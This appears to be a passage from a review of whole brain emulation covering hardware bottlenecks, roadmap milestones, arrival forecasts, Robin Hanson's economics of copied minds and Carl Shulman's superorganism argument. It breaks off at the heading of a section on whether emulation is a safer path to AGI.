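The run on LineShine sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS, about 1% of the 2.2 × 10¹⁸ that the nodes it used could reach according to the machine's specifications. Supercomputers run most efficiently when they do many calculations on each number they fetch from memory. When a spike reaches a synapse, the processor has to fetch that synapse's data from a scattered location and then does only a little arithmetic with it, so it spends most of its time waiting for data.

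By the roadmap's figures, a level 4 model takes up 8,000 terabytes, and updating every synapse a thousand times a second means reading all of it a thousand times a second, or 8 million terabytes a second. The fast memory in LineShine's 45,360 processors can supply about 181,000 terabytes a second altogether, so the machine would run the model at least 44 times slower than real time, even though it has twice the FLOPS that the roadmap asks for. In practice it would be slower still, because less than a fifth of the model would fit in the fast memory.

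Communication between nodes is the other bottleneck. A spike is a tiny message that has to reach thousands of places. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, each process (one of sixteen programs running on every node) sends spikes to an average of about 19,000 others. The average message is 357 bytes, but network links work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes, so sending each message separately would use about 4% of a link's capacity. Their software bundles messages going the same way. Because real spikes take time to travel along an axon, it can also send many of them before they are due at the receiving neuron. Together these measures made the simulation 59% to 262% faster than standard methods.

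According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years for decades, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold every two years and the rate at which they can exchange data 1.4-fold. The report names memory capacity and the links between chips, rather than processing power, as the main hardware obstacles to emulating mammalian brains. For example, a single modern graphics chip is fast enough for the simpler models of a mouse brain, but it holds at most 288 gigabytes, and these models need one to two terabytes.

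Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated some of this. They noted that memory capacity was growing much faster than the speed of reading it, and suggested using many processors with their own memory instead of a few powerful ones. They also called communication between processors a major bottleneck. But their tables have no column for memory speed or communication, and their closing discussion names raw computing power as one of the two factors most likely to limit large simulations.

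A program can save memory by generating each neuron's connections from a fixed random seed whenever the neuron fires, instead of storing them. The seed produces the same connections every time. In a test by Feng and colleagues, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 22% of the usual amount. Izhikevich used the same method in 2005 to simulate 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors. Sandberg and Bostrom remarked that it made his model ill suited to emulation. A person's synapses differ from random ones because of what that person has learned, so an emulation has to store them.

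Having the computer work only when spikes arrive is more promising, because it reduces arithmetic and data traffic without discarding anything about the individual. Neuromorphic chips, which borrow features of the brain's design, do this in hardware. The largest such system described in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, about a seventy-fifth of the neurons in a human brain. The method works best with simple neuron models. Voltages in a Hodgkin-Huxley model change continuously, so the computer has to keep updating them even when no spikes arrive. In a dense network with high firing rates, managing the queue of spikes can also cancel much of the reduction in work.

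## When emulation might arrive: the forecasts and their record

Sandberg and Bostrom's tables show when enough computing would become affordable to emulate a human brain at each level of detail. These are the earliest possible years for a human emulation, since scanning or neuroscience may take longer. Sandberg and Bostrom never predicted a year for the first one. They hoped such years would show whether emulation was close enough for governments to care about, and whether another technology might overtake it.

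*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* gives only a conditional date. If compartment models (level 5) are detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. The gap comes from brain size, since a mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a person. Computing power per dollar takes 11 or 19 years to grow a thousandfold, depending on which of the roadmap's two trends is used.

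The mid-century estimate covers only computing power, and it still looks reasonable. On the slower trend, which supercomputer prices have roughly followed since 2008, a billion dollars would buy enough computing power for a level 5 emulation in 2049.

The roadmap's closing discussion gives no date. It concludes that emulation at the level of neurons and synapses needs modest gains in microscope resolution, more automation, a research push on inferring function from structure, and roughly normal progress in computers and neural modelling. Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. They thought computing power and funding for large scanning facilities were most likely to limit the work.

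### The milestones

The roadmap has two phases. In the first, researchers find out how much detail an emulation needs and join scanning, interpretation and simulation into one automated process. In the second, they apply that process to larger and larger brains.

| Milestone | What it requires | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth models | Neural systems that biologists already understand, for checking scans and simulations | Partly met, for example by the fly's feeding circuit |
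| Appropriate level | Finding where scale separation occurs, if it does | Not met |
| Body simulation | An adequate virtual body and surroundings | Met for the fly, roughly |
| Function deduction | Reading all the relevant properties of neurons and synapses from a scan | Not met |
| Complete inventory | The connections and electrical properties of every cell and synapse in a system | Not met, even for the worm |
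| Automated pipeline | Turning tissue into a simulation without much human help | Not met |
| Organism simulation | Nervous system, body and environment together, typical of the species | Partly met for worm and fly |
| Partial emulation | A retina, ganglion or similar system, built from a scanned brain | Not met, though the fly feeding model comes close |
| Worm | A whole emulation from scan data | Not met |
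| Insect or snail | A whole emulation that can learn | Not met |
| Mouse or rat | The same for a small mammal | Not met |
| Large mammal | Tests of individuality, memory, skills and safety | Not met |
| Human | An emulation that can interact with people | Not met |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Eon Systems would presumably say it has emulated an insect, but its virtual fly cannot learn. The roadmap's ideal test of a simulated body was to connect a real animal to it and fool the animal, a much higher standard than the virtual fly bodies have met.

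Eighteen years after the roadmap, nobody has emulated a whole animal. Mapping has gone much better, and Carboncopies says the primary challenge today is turning connectomes into working emulations. According to the Asimov Press essay, a viable emulation needs a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model has all of these.

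Emulating the worm would take very little computing power, but researchers still lack measurements of how its neurons work. This counts against the expectation that computing power and money for scanning would be the most likely limits. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names more and better experimental data as the main need, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated part of this. They listed measuring functional information from images among the areas that most needed support. Few researchers worked on it, and it had no large market to fund it, whereas computers improve because millions of people buy them. This also made progress in the area the hardest to forecast.

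### Which capability comes last

Scanning, interpretation and simulation draw on different fields, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought the three were unlikely to mature at the same time. How much warning people get would depend on which one matures last.

If computing is the last obstacle, researchers will already be able to scan a brain and turn the scan into a model, but they will only be able to afford to run small ones. As computers get cheaper, they will emulate insects first, then mice, then monkeys, which gives society some time to adapt, but not much. On the roadmap's faster computing trend, a mouse emulation would precede a human one by 11 years, a cat by under six and a macaque by about three. On the slower trend, the gaps would be 19, ten and five years.

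If neuroscience is the last obstacle, large computers and good scanners will already exist when somebody learns to turn a scan into a working model. The method may then work on complicated brains soon after simple ones, and even a fairly small project could move quickly from one to the other. People might have little time to consider human emulation before it arrives.

Progress in scanning could be sudden or gradual. A late breakthrough in resolution would be sudden. If the microscopes are good enough but too slow, progress depends on buying more of them, which gives governments and investors more control. Money helps less when the obstacle is a lack of understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom expected large investors to wait for solid demonstrations and a plausible route to profit, so much of the money might arrive after the hardest problems were solved and go straight into scaling up.

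The argument is sound but limited, because it treats each capability as if it arrived for all brains at once. At present, the obstacle to emulating a worm is interpretation, while a human emulation also lacks a scan. If a laboratory learned to infer function from fly scans next year, today's microscopes would still be far too slow to image a human brain. Building faster ones would take time and money, and people would probably notice. A sudden human emulation therefore seems likely only if scientists remain unable to interpret scans for long enough that brain scanning becomes cheap for other reasons.

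### FHI's 2011 poll

On 16 January 2011 FHI polled people at its Winter Intelligence conference. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. The main question was when human-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming no global catastrophe. The questionnaire defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. An emulation would count, but so would any other sufficiently capable AI.

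| Chance of human-level machine intelligence | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 |
| 90% | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 |

These figures leave out two people who thought it would never happen. Three others put the eventual chance between 50% and 90%. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* gives 2015 as the first quartile in the top row, but that year is the lowest single answer in the original.

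Thirty-two respondents also predicted how closely the first such machine would resemble a human brain. Eight chose whole brain emulation, twelve chose something substantially inspired by biology, and twelve chose a completely artificial design. With so few answers, this is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The poll gives no date for emulation, but several respondents named an emulated mouse, dog or monkey as a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years.

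The remaining questions covered who would build such a machine, whether the results would be good or bad, and what the respondents did and knew. Respondents also made one short-term forecast, the probability that IBM's Watson would beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. We can't judge from one success how well the same people could predict events forty years ahead. AI Impacts points out that people who attend a conference on the effects of AI probably expect it sooner than comparable experts do.

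### Where "50% by 2064" comes from

Sandberg discussed whether emulation is possible at all in a book chapter on feasibility, published in 2013. A working paper from the following year refers readers to that chapter for the assumptions, and asks when emulation would arrive if they hold. In it, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, extends the roadmap's method of looking for the year when resources meet requirements, which he credits to Toby Ord. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times. Each run goes as follows:

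1. Draw the level of detail from a bell curve centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a spread of about one level. This choice follows the 2007 workshop. The roadmap's tables then give the computing power required, C.
2. Draw a budget, B, between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Take a random sample of historical computing prices and fit an S-shaped curve, M(t), for the computing power a dollar buys in year t. The curve eventually levels off.
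4. Draw a date within the next 30 years for the start of serious work on brain-scale scanning.
5. Draw the time until scanning succeeds, typically about ten years after that start, with a standard deviation of ten.
6. Draw the time until neuroscientists can turn a scan into a running model, counted from the same start but with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Hardware is ready in the first year when M(t) × B ≥ C, and emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready:

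arrival = max(hardware, scanning, neuroscience).

In 100,000 runs, the median arrival date was 2064, which is the source of the often-quoted 50% chance of emulation by that year. The quartiles were 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% of the probability fell before 2040. The 2008 roadmap gives no probability for any year.

The 50% figure is also conditional on emulation arriving at all ("if it ever arrives"). In a fifth of the runs, computing power levelled off before it was sufficient for emulation. If those runs count as failures, the model's probability of emulation by 2064 is about 40%, which still assumes that emulation is possible in principle.

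The result depends heavily on the price data and the curve. The main version uses data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. Earlier versions of the paper used data from the economist William Nordhaus, and an appendix uses an exponential curve with no upper limit.

| Data and curve | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Runs where computers never suffice | Last to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
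| Koh and Magee, levelling off | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% | Computing 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Nordhaus, levelling off | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% | Neuroscience 51%, computing 32%, scanning 17% |
| Exponential growth | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None | Usually computing |

Sandberg says that using other data and curves doesn't drastically change his conclusions, but a shift of half a century is drastic for a forecast of arrival dates. The most likely last bottleneck also differs between the first two rows, which changes how much warning there would be.

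Robin Hanson objected to the levelling off in *Computing cost floor soon*, a reply to an earlier version with the 2059 median. He complained that computing costs in the model approach a permanent floor by about 2040, so in many runs growing a brain in a womb would remain cheaper forever than building an equivalent computer. He also thought that a budget that never grows implied an end to economic growth. Both criticisms seem right. But removing the floor did not make the forecast earlier, because the exponential curve followed the slow long-run trend and missed a speed-up after 2000.

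Some of the fitted curves are wrong in the other direction. In the most optimistic 5% of scenarios, a dollar in 2100 buys more than 10⁵² operations a second. That is hundreds of times the physical limit Sandberg cites in a footnote for a kilogram of matter.

There may also be a mistake in the units. Sandberg describes 10²⁷ MIPS (millions of instructions per second) as roughly what a protein-level simulation needs, but the roadmap's figure for that level is 10²⁶ FLOPS, or only about 10²⁰ MIPS. The error could be only in the text. If the model itself used the wrong units, its computing requirement was about a million times too high, and ordinary computers would need over thirty years to make up the difference at the roadmap's rate of improvement. The 2064 median would move by less, since scanning and neuroscience would still delay emulation in many of the model's runs.

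The model does quantify the sudden-arrival argument. When neuroscience or scanning comes last, computers have had time to become much more powerful than one emulation requires. On the first day, a million dollars would usually pay for enough computing power to run fewer than a thousand emulations, but in the most extreme quarter of cases it would pay for enough to run several billion. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take those cases. In some runs, a single emulation would use more electricity than the whole world produced in 2010, and the model does not include the cost of that electricity.

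He also warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses. Its precise median therefore deserves little weight, but the model is useful for seeing how the guesses interact, and anyone who disagrees with a guess can change it.

Other forecasts from the same period have different weaknesses. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall*, argues that most of them consider only a fraction of the technologies that emulation depends on, so they may leave out a slow one. Proofreading is an example, since Sandberg's model has no separate step for it.

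In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, submitted in 2013, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) asked whether emulation was plausible by 2063. They built four scenarios from two main uncertainties: whether engineers could build minuscule probes to record from inside a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. They thought it most likely that emulation would arrive and people would use it for moderately cooperative ends.

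Their date looks close to Sandberg's, but it is the end of the period they chose to study, so the agreement means little. The probes are also a weak basis for a forecast. According to the Foresight Institute, David Dalrymple listed one version, tiny implants that communicate by ultrasound, among the approaches he thought would not work at the 2023 workshop on emulation. Progress in mapping neural wiring since 2013 has come from dead tissue.

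### Estimates since 2023

The shortest timeline came from the same workshop, where Robert McIntyre of Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, by 2028. He hoped that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, could learn the "structural language" of the brain as they had learned human language. He also wanted researchers to start with simpler brains. Less than two years remain, and nobody has mapped even a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses, so this timeline deserves almost no weight.

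Dalrymple presented a ten-year plan ending in 2033. He set that deadline based on how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive, so it is little evidence of how long the work would take. Logan Collins suggested that one specially built X-ray beamline could image a human brain in about a year, though he acknowledged that images sharp enough for tracing might take longer. Hanson said the age of emulations could begin "in the next century", which might mean within a hundred years or after 2100. His talk was mainly about what would happen then and adds little evidence on timing.

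Some scientists expect a much longer wait. Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* reproduces a 2025 article by a neuroscientist who would be shocked if mind uploading worked within 100 years but thinks it might within 200. He points out that scientists cannot yet replace a single real neuron with an artificial one. This suggests how little they can reproduce, but an emulation made from a dead brain would not require fitting artificial neurons into living tissue. His figures are best read as one expert's intuition, and nobody has good grounds for predicting 100 years rather than 200.

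The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* gives no dates and says that a synapse-level map of a human brain is currently far from feasible, both technically and economically. Current scanning speeds strongly support this assessment, but we cannot infer from it how long such a map will remain infeasible.

By contrast, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* shows the cost of mapping falling towards about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a human connectome would cost around $86 billion, which is within the paper's threshold budget of $100 billion. The last hundredfold fall took about four decades, so another by 2030 would be much faster. The projection depends on methods that nobody has yet tried on a whole mammalian brain, and it covers only mapping a brain, not emulating one.

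The Asimov Press essay is the best-informed of the recent forecasts. Its author began as a sceptic, spent a year on the subject and talked to more than fifty researchers. He now thinks a human emulation is likely "in the next few decades" and that the first emulations of fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years. His forecast for human emulation depends on enormous investment that nobody has promised. The forecast for small animals is more useful because people will be able to check it soon.

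AI may upset all of these dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that prediction markets and models based on computing trends now put human-level AI in the 2030s. Language models drafted most of this RAND review, and researchers checked it. A large survey of AI researchers gives a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, close to the 2050 date from FHI's poll. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters in this area can't check their accuracy because none of their forecasts have resolved.

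Sandberg and Bostrom expected that if AI came first, some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulation would disappear, but they also thought powerful AI could greatly speed up neuroscience. Neither their extrapolation nor Sandberg's model includes either effect, so emulation could arrive much earlier or later than either estimate.

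## The economics of a society of emulations

Sandberg and Bostrom did not analyse what emulation might do to the economy, because the workshop had set social questions aside. They cite two articles by Robin Hanson for the claim that "copyable brains" could have an immense economic impact, and four of his works in a later passage about investors. Hanson was the obvious choice because he was a professor of economics at George Mason University and a research associate at FHI, had attended the workshop, and had been writing about the subject since 1994. But the roadmap's economic case therefore depends almost entirely on the work of one participant.

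In *The economics of brain emulations*, Hanson (2009) complains that technologists foresee a technology in some detail and then use amateur intuitions about society to predict its effects. He instead assumes one new technology, cheap copies of human minds, and applies ordinary economics to it.

### From copied minds to falling wages

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson assumes that scientists learn to emulate brains before anyone can write software with human-level intelligence. He called these emulations "uploads" then and now calls them "ems".

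Robin Hanson argues that human intelligence remains very productive without human-level AI, so a machine that supplies it would be worth a lot of money. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article the roadmap cites, he points out that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Cheaper workers would therefore affect nearly everything, while even radical nanotechnology would only cheapen the equipment used in manufacturing, which accounted for less than a tenth of American output.

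Copies would also be much cheaper than new people, because a copy starts with everything the original knows, while a child takes years to raise and train. Hanson guessed in 2008 that building the first em might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

Someone also has to agree to be copied. Hanson imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would start without her possessions, spouse or job. She may agree if she expects the copy's life to be worth living. It could be, even if the copy began in debt for its hardware, provided lawyers earn enough to repay the loan. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until lawyers' pay falls to the lowest income at which she would still agree.

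Even if most emulations (ems) refused to be copied, copies of a few willing ones could fill a whole profession, as long as there were too many willing ems to collude to keep their pay high. A large share of contract lawyers, for example, might be copies of one woman. If no em knew a trade, lenders could pay for one to learn it and then copy the trained em.

Hanson expected these changes to take time. Early ems would lack good bodies, so they would threaten programmers' jobs before janitors'. People learn most jobs by working alongside others, which is hard to speed up, and a profession full of copies might lack the variety of thought that creative work needs. Where training is expensive, a family of copies could limit its numbers to keep pay above cost and recover the investment, though probably only until a rival family learned the same trade.

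### A worked example

Suppose a computer that runs one em at human speed costs $100,000 and wears out after five years, and that power, cooling, space and the em's other needs cost $10,000 a year. The em then costs $30,000 a year, before interest. If contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year, a lender who pays for the computer can recover the money in about nine months. Lenders will keep financing copies until a year of legal work sells for little more than $30,000, and human lawyers will have to accept that pay or leave the profession.

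Running speed doesn't change this by itself. If a computer ten times as fast costs ten times as much to buy and run, its em does ten years' work in one calendar year for $300,000, which is still $30,000 per year of work. Hanson allows for this by measuring em wages by work done rather than time spent. Cheaper hardware does change the result. If all the costs fall tenfold, a year of legal work sells for about $3,000, which is enough for an em to live on but not for a human in a rich country.

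Current hardware costs far more than this. At the price per FLOPS of the supercomputer El Capitan, a computer fast enough for the roadmap's level 4 would cost about $350 million per em. The price of supercomputer speed has been falling tenfold every six or seven years, and at that rate it would take over twenty years to reach $100,000. The compartment models of level 5 would take about 45 to 53 years to reach that price using the roadmap's figure of 10²² FLOPS, or 39 to 46 years using the corrected figure of 10²¹. Hanson's 1994 figures assumed 10¹⁵ instructions a second, a thousandth of the roadmap's requirement for level 4.

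### Why the economy might double every month

Machines have been replacing workers for centuries without causing an explosion of growth. Hanson argues that this is because a machine competes with people at some tasks but makes their other work more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands but raised the pay of machinists and car designers. So far the gains have outweighed the losses. An em, however, would be about as good as a person at almost every task. Once ems became slightly cheaper than people, they would take over a huge number of jobs at about the same time.

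After that, factories could produce workers who could build more factories. In the example, an em that earns $150,000 a year leaves $120,000 after all costs, enough for 1.2 more computers. If the owners reinvest everything, the number of ems doubles about every seven months. If pay falls to $50,000, doubling takes three and a half years, and at $30,000 growth stops. Falling wages would therefore end the boom unless hardware kept getting cheaper or ems more productive.

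Hanson expects hardware to keep getting cheaper. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and a larger market for computers should speed up their improvement. He adds that making and retiring workers as needed could by itself double or quadruple growth rates.

He takes his doubling times from history rather than from a calculation like this one. He divides the human past into eras of roughly steady growth, which he measures by population for hunter-gatherers and by output or population for later eras.

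| Era | Doubling time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 10 by 2008 |

Economic growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. Hanson wrote that if something similar happened again, the economy would double every week to every month. His own figures give a slower range of about three weeks to three months, which is a 15-year doubling time divided by 250 and by 60.

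Even a monthly doubling would require each computer to earn back its price in just over six weeks. At $150,000 a year, an em earns about $17,000 in six weeks, so its computer could cost no more than that, even with no other expenses. At $30,000 a year, the limit would be about $3,500. Output would also grow 4,096-fold in a year, and it is hard to see how power and cooling supplies could keep up for long.

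The historical pattern is weak evidence too, because it rests on two transitions and on rough estimates of prehistoric populations. Hanson accepts that nobody should confidently expect it to continue, but he thinks it would be foolish to ignore it. The pattern is also a poor guide to timing. Hanson wrote in 2008 that the next transition was already overdue, judging by the number of doublings in earlier eras, but that a comparison with the growth of animal brains before humans put it around 2075.

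An earlier model of Hanson's gave a still later date. His 1998 article, as summarised in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, describes a slow and a fast mode of growth. In the slow mode, people's preference for spending now over spending later limits the return on investment. In the fast mode, only the world's total wealth limits how much people invest. Historical trends suggested a switch in about a century and a half, unless a new technology brought it forward. The claim that ems would speed up growth is much better supported than any particular doubling time or date.

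### What would happen to everyone else

Some people might still earn good wages, because rich customers may want humans to serve or entertain them. If ems took over every task, most humans could no longer live on their wages. Owners of land, and of businesses that build or maintain the machines, would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. Hanson thinks a small part of that wealth would let all humans live comfortably. In 1994 he advised readers to prepare by spreading their assets across shares and property, and perhaps selling fractions of their future wages.

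*The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009) notes that this assumes consumers own enough of the economy for investment income to replace their wages. Many people own little besides their ability to work, which would lose value. Hanson proposes to help them with a tax on ems and on copying. He prefers this to a ban because total wealth would still grow faster than it would without ems. He concedes that governments often fail to arrange such deals. He also notes that if each copy counts as a person, the tax takes money from the poor and gives it to the relatively rich.

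The ems might also stop paying. Hanson replies that short people don't murder tall people in their sleep, and that children don't seize their parents' pensions. People who live and trade together rarely split into such groups to fight, partly because anyone who joins a massacre has to wonder who will be next. Wars and revolts are more common between separate nations or segregated classes. He therefore wants ems to live, work and lend under the same institutions as humans, and he warns against especially heavy taxes on them.

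This is a fair explanation of why pensioners are safe today, but Hanson's picture of em life undermines it. He expects billions of ems to share a skyscraper, at rents that exclude most humans. Some would have bodies about seven millimetres tall and live 260 times as fast as people. A human's twenty-year retirement would last 5,200 years for such an em, and human property rights would have to survive that long in a place where hardly any humans lived. Because humans would live apart from ems and at a different speed, they look more like Hanson's separate nations than like his short people.

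### Free workers or property

Hanson lists four possible legal positions for a poor em. It might work illegally or be a slave of its creator or owner. A free em might rent its body and face eviction if it could not pay, or be in debt for its body and face repossession. He doubts that governments could prevent all four, because the profits would create a large black market. He also thinks his conclusions about wages and growth hardly depend on which is most common, since competition pushes pay towards the cost of hardware in every case.

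That is plausible for prices and output, but an em's legal position would matter enormously to the em and to whoever paid for the first one. Sandberg and Bostrom ask what early developers could own, and how secure and long-lasting their investment would be. They write that a company without a good prospect of preferential ownership is unlikely to pursue the project.

They do not say what the company would own. Patents might cover scanning methods and software, but most of the value would be in the trained mind. If the law treats that mind as a person, the company may own nothing and only be owed a debt, and the em could work for a competitor. Owning the em would secure the investment best, but Hanson considers treating ems as property especially unwise, because slaves have often rebelled.

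Investors might make safer profits earlier from products that need far less than a human emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom expected high demand for virtual test animals in medical research, if anyone could make them realistic enough, and for virtual bodies on which doctors could try out treatments. These products also raise fewer questions about ownership, though Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that concern for animal welfare might eventually extend to emulated animals.

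Theft would be another danger. Hanson wrote that an em who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into working as slaves. He expected ems to be somewhat paranoid about security, and perhaps to prefer bodies whose skulls self-destruct when someone breaks in.

### Copies that act as one agent

Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, thought that many of these problems would disappear if copies cared about each other more than about themselves. He gave a seminar on the idea in Oxford in January 2010, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010). In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman takes the feasibility of emulation from the roadmap and the fall in wages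 from Hanson. He argues that the survivors of the competition would be superorganisms, groups of related ems whose members will each sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Such a group could save an em at its most alert and productive. For each short task, it would start a fresh copy from that saved state and delete it afterwards. No copy would be tired or bored, and Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold for work that takes less than an hour. The group could also try different training methods, or the equivalent of drugs and brain surgery, on thousands of copies and delete all but the best, though ems who feared deletion would refuse to take part in either practice.

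The group could maintain loyalty in a similar way, by testing a saved em exhaustively and then running copies of it only briefly, before their experiences changed their values. It could also keep its labour scarce by limiting its own numbers, without needing a court to enforce a patent.

Shulman thinks some people already have attitudes suited to a superorganism. More than a third of philosophers in a 2009 survey accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds a copy elsewhere. A soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do it many times if other copies of her could carry on her life. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage in productivity would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers. A country that banned superorganisms might soon fall behind one that allowed them.

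Superorganisms would also be more dangerous in war. Suppose a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Ordinary people would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism might accept the losses because it could replace them as it built new hardware. Shulman adds that teams of loyal copies could police a treaty, or an entire population, so thoroughly that a single world authority would become possible, for good or ill. Writers on emulation safety have taken up this part of the argument.

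In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that copies of one well-trained em may dominate a line of work and cooperate slightly better as a result. He doubts that this would extend to whole civilisations. Families and firms share values more than nations do, which suggests that keeping values aligned gets harder as groups grow. Repeatedly restarting from one saved mind also wastes what the copies learn, because there may be no way to merge the skills of a thousand copies who have each learned a different job. Ems could get most of the benefits of cooperation from property, contracts and trade. A copy could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

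The objection about learning is strong, though Shulman partly anticipates it by letting the group save a new version after useful training. Hanson and Shulman disagree less about deletion than their exchange suggests. Hanson wrote in 1994 that competition would favour ems who saw the end of a short-lived copy as not much worse than forgetting a party because they had been drunk. If he is right, the ems Shulman's argument depends on would be common, and the remaining dispute is over how large their groups could grow.

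### What *The Age of Em* added

By 2016 Hanson had expanded the argument into a book, *The Age of Em*. He expects cheap ems within perhaps a century and an economy that doubles every few weeks. As in 1994, his core argument is that one em can be trained for a job and then copied a million times. The book adds detail by applying standard results from physics, computer science and economics to the em world.

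Hanson told Gizmodo that most ems would do desk jobs such as engineering or finance in virtual offices, and spend almost all their leisure in virtual reality. Others would have robot bodies shaped for cleaning or assembly. Because ems can meet without moving their hardware, they would avoid most of the traffic that limits human cities. Hanson pictures a few huge, tall, hot cities packed with computers, with pipes of cooling fluid taking up about half the volume.

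The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), accepted the technology for the sake of argument and still found the reasoning not very rigorous. More detailed predictions are also less certain, because each further claim about how ems would live depends on the claims before it. The prediction that ems would lower wages therefore deserves more confidence than the prediction about pipes.

### Would their lives be worth living?

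In Hanson's scenario, an em's pay might barely cover a tiny body, a few cubic centimetres of space, a few watts of power and a network connection. Few ems could afford immortality, or the em equivalent of children. Investors would scan people who were flexible, cooperative and productive, and copy those who did best. The result might be trillions of copies of a few very docile minds. Hanson says someone would probably use torture to change ems' values if it worked, though he doesn't advocate this and suspects ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

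Bostrom, who co-wrote the roadmap, had already raised a broader worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that evolution could go on producing complex, intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating everything that makes it worthwhile. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of his later book on AI, describes an extreme case in which minds that are not conscious work best, leaving an advanced civilisation with nobody to benefit from it. In less extreme cases, ems' happiness might depend on whether happy workers produce more.

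Hanson replies that ems who make copies choose many poorer lives over one richer life, much as parents accept the expense of children. He also doesn't expect them to become as poor as possible, because selection would remove only the comforts that don't add enough to long-term productivity to justify their expense. He considers other people's distaste for this future hasty, and compares it to parents disowning children for betraying the family's values.

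The comparison with parents is reasonable for the first few copies, but it becomes weaker as selection continues. Ems less willing to live this way would leave few copies, so the willingness of those who remain would be poor evidence that their lives were good. Shulman suggests selecting and testing the first ems for benevolence as well as productivity, which addresses this directly, but a company competing on price would have little reason to pay for it.

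### If other AI comes first

The scenario assumes that emulation arrives before other human-level AI. In 1994, Hanson based this assumption on nine years of AI research, which had left him thinking that intelligence might be one of the hardest things anyone tries to design. In 2008 he still guessed that copying the brain was the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century. When Gizmodo asked why advanced algorithms would not do the work instead of ems, he began by pointing out that people have been trying to automate jobs for centuries.

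This order of events now looks unlikely. Prediction markets put human-level AI in the 2030s, while the most optimistic reading of the roadmap puts human emulation around mid-century. AI would probably also be cheaper to run. If Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate is right, AI would need a thousandth of the computing power in the roadmap's level 4 estimate. It could then do the lawyer's work in the example for about $30 a year, and an em would not earn enough to pay for its own computer. People might still want to be emulated to survive, but lenders would have no reason to finance copies.

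Much of Hanson's growth argument would still apply, because it requires only machines that can do most important mental tasks as well as people. The problem of people who own nothing except their ability to work would also remain, and he gave the same advice about saving for both cases. Predictions that depend on the workers being copied people, such as labour markets full of one woman's copies and competition among human personalities, would no longer follow.

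## Whether emulation is a safer path to advanced AI

In his economic work, Hanson assumes that emulation comes before other human-level AI. For several years after the roadmap came out, people at FHI and the Singularity Institute argued about whether that order was desirable. They mostly compared emulation with synthetic AI, which engineers design without copying a brain. They also worried about neuromorphic AI, which engineers would build from partial knowledge of how brains work, without copying any individual brain. Either kind would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it could do nearly all the mental work that people do.

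Anna Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that in an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, the "vast majority" of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. One participant later recalled that the only people who disagreed were building AGI themselves. Many participants already feared AGI, so the poll is weak evidence of what experts in general believed.

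### The case for emulation first

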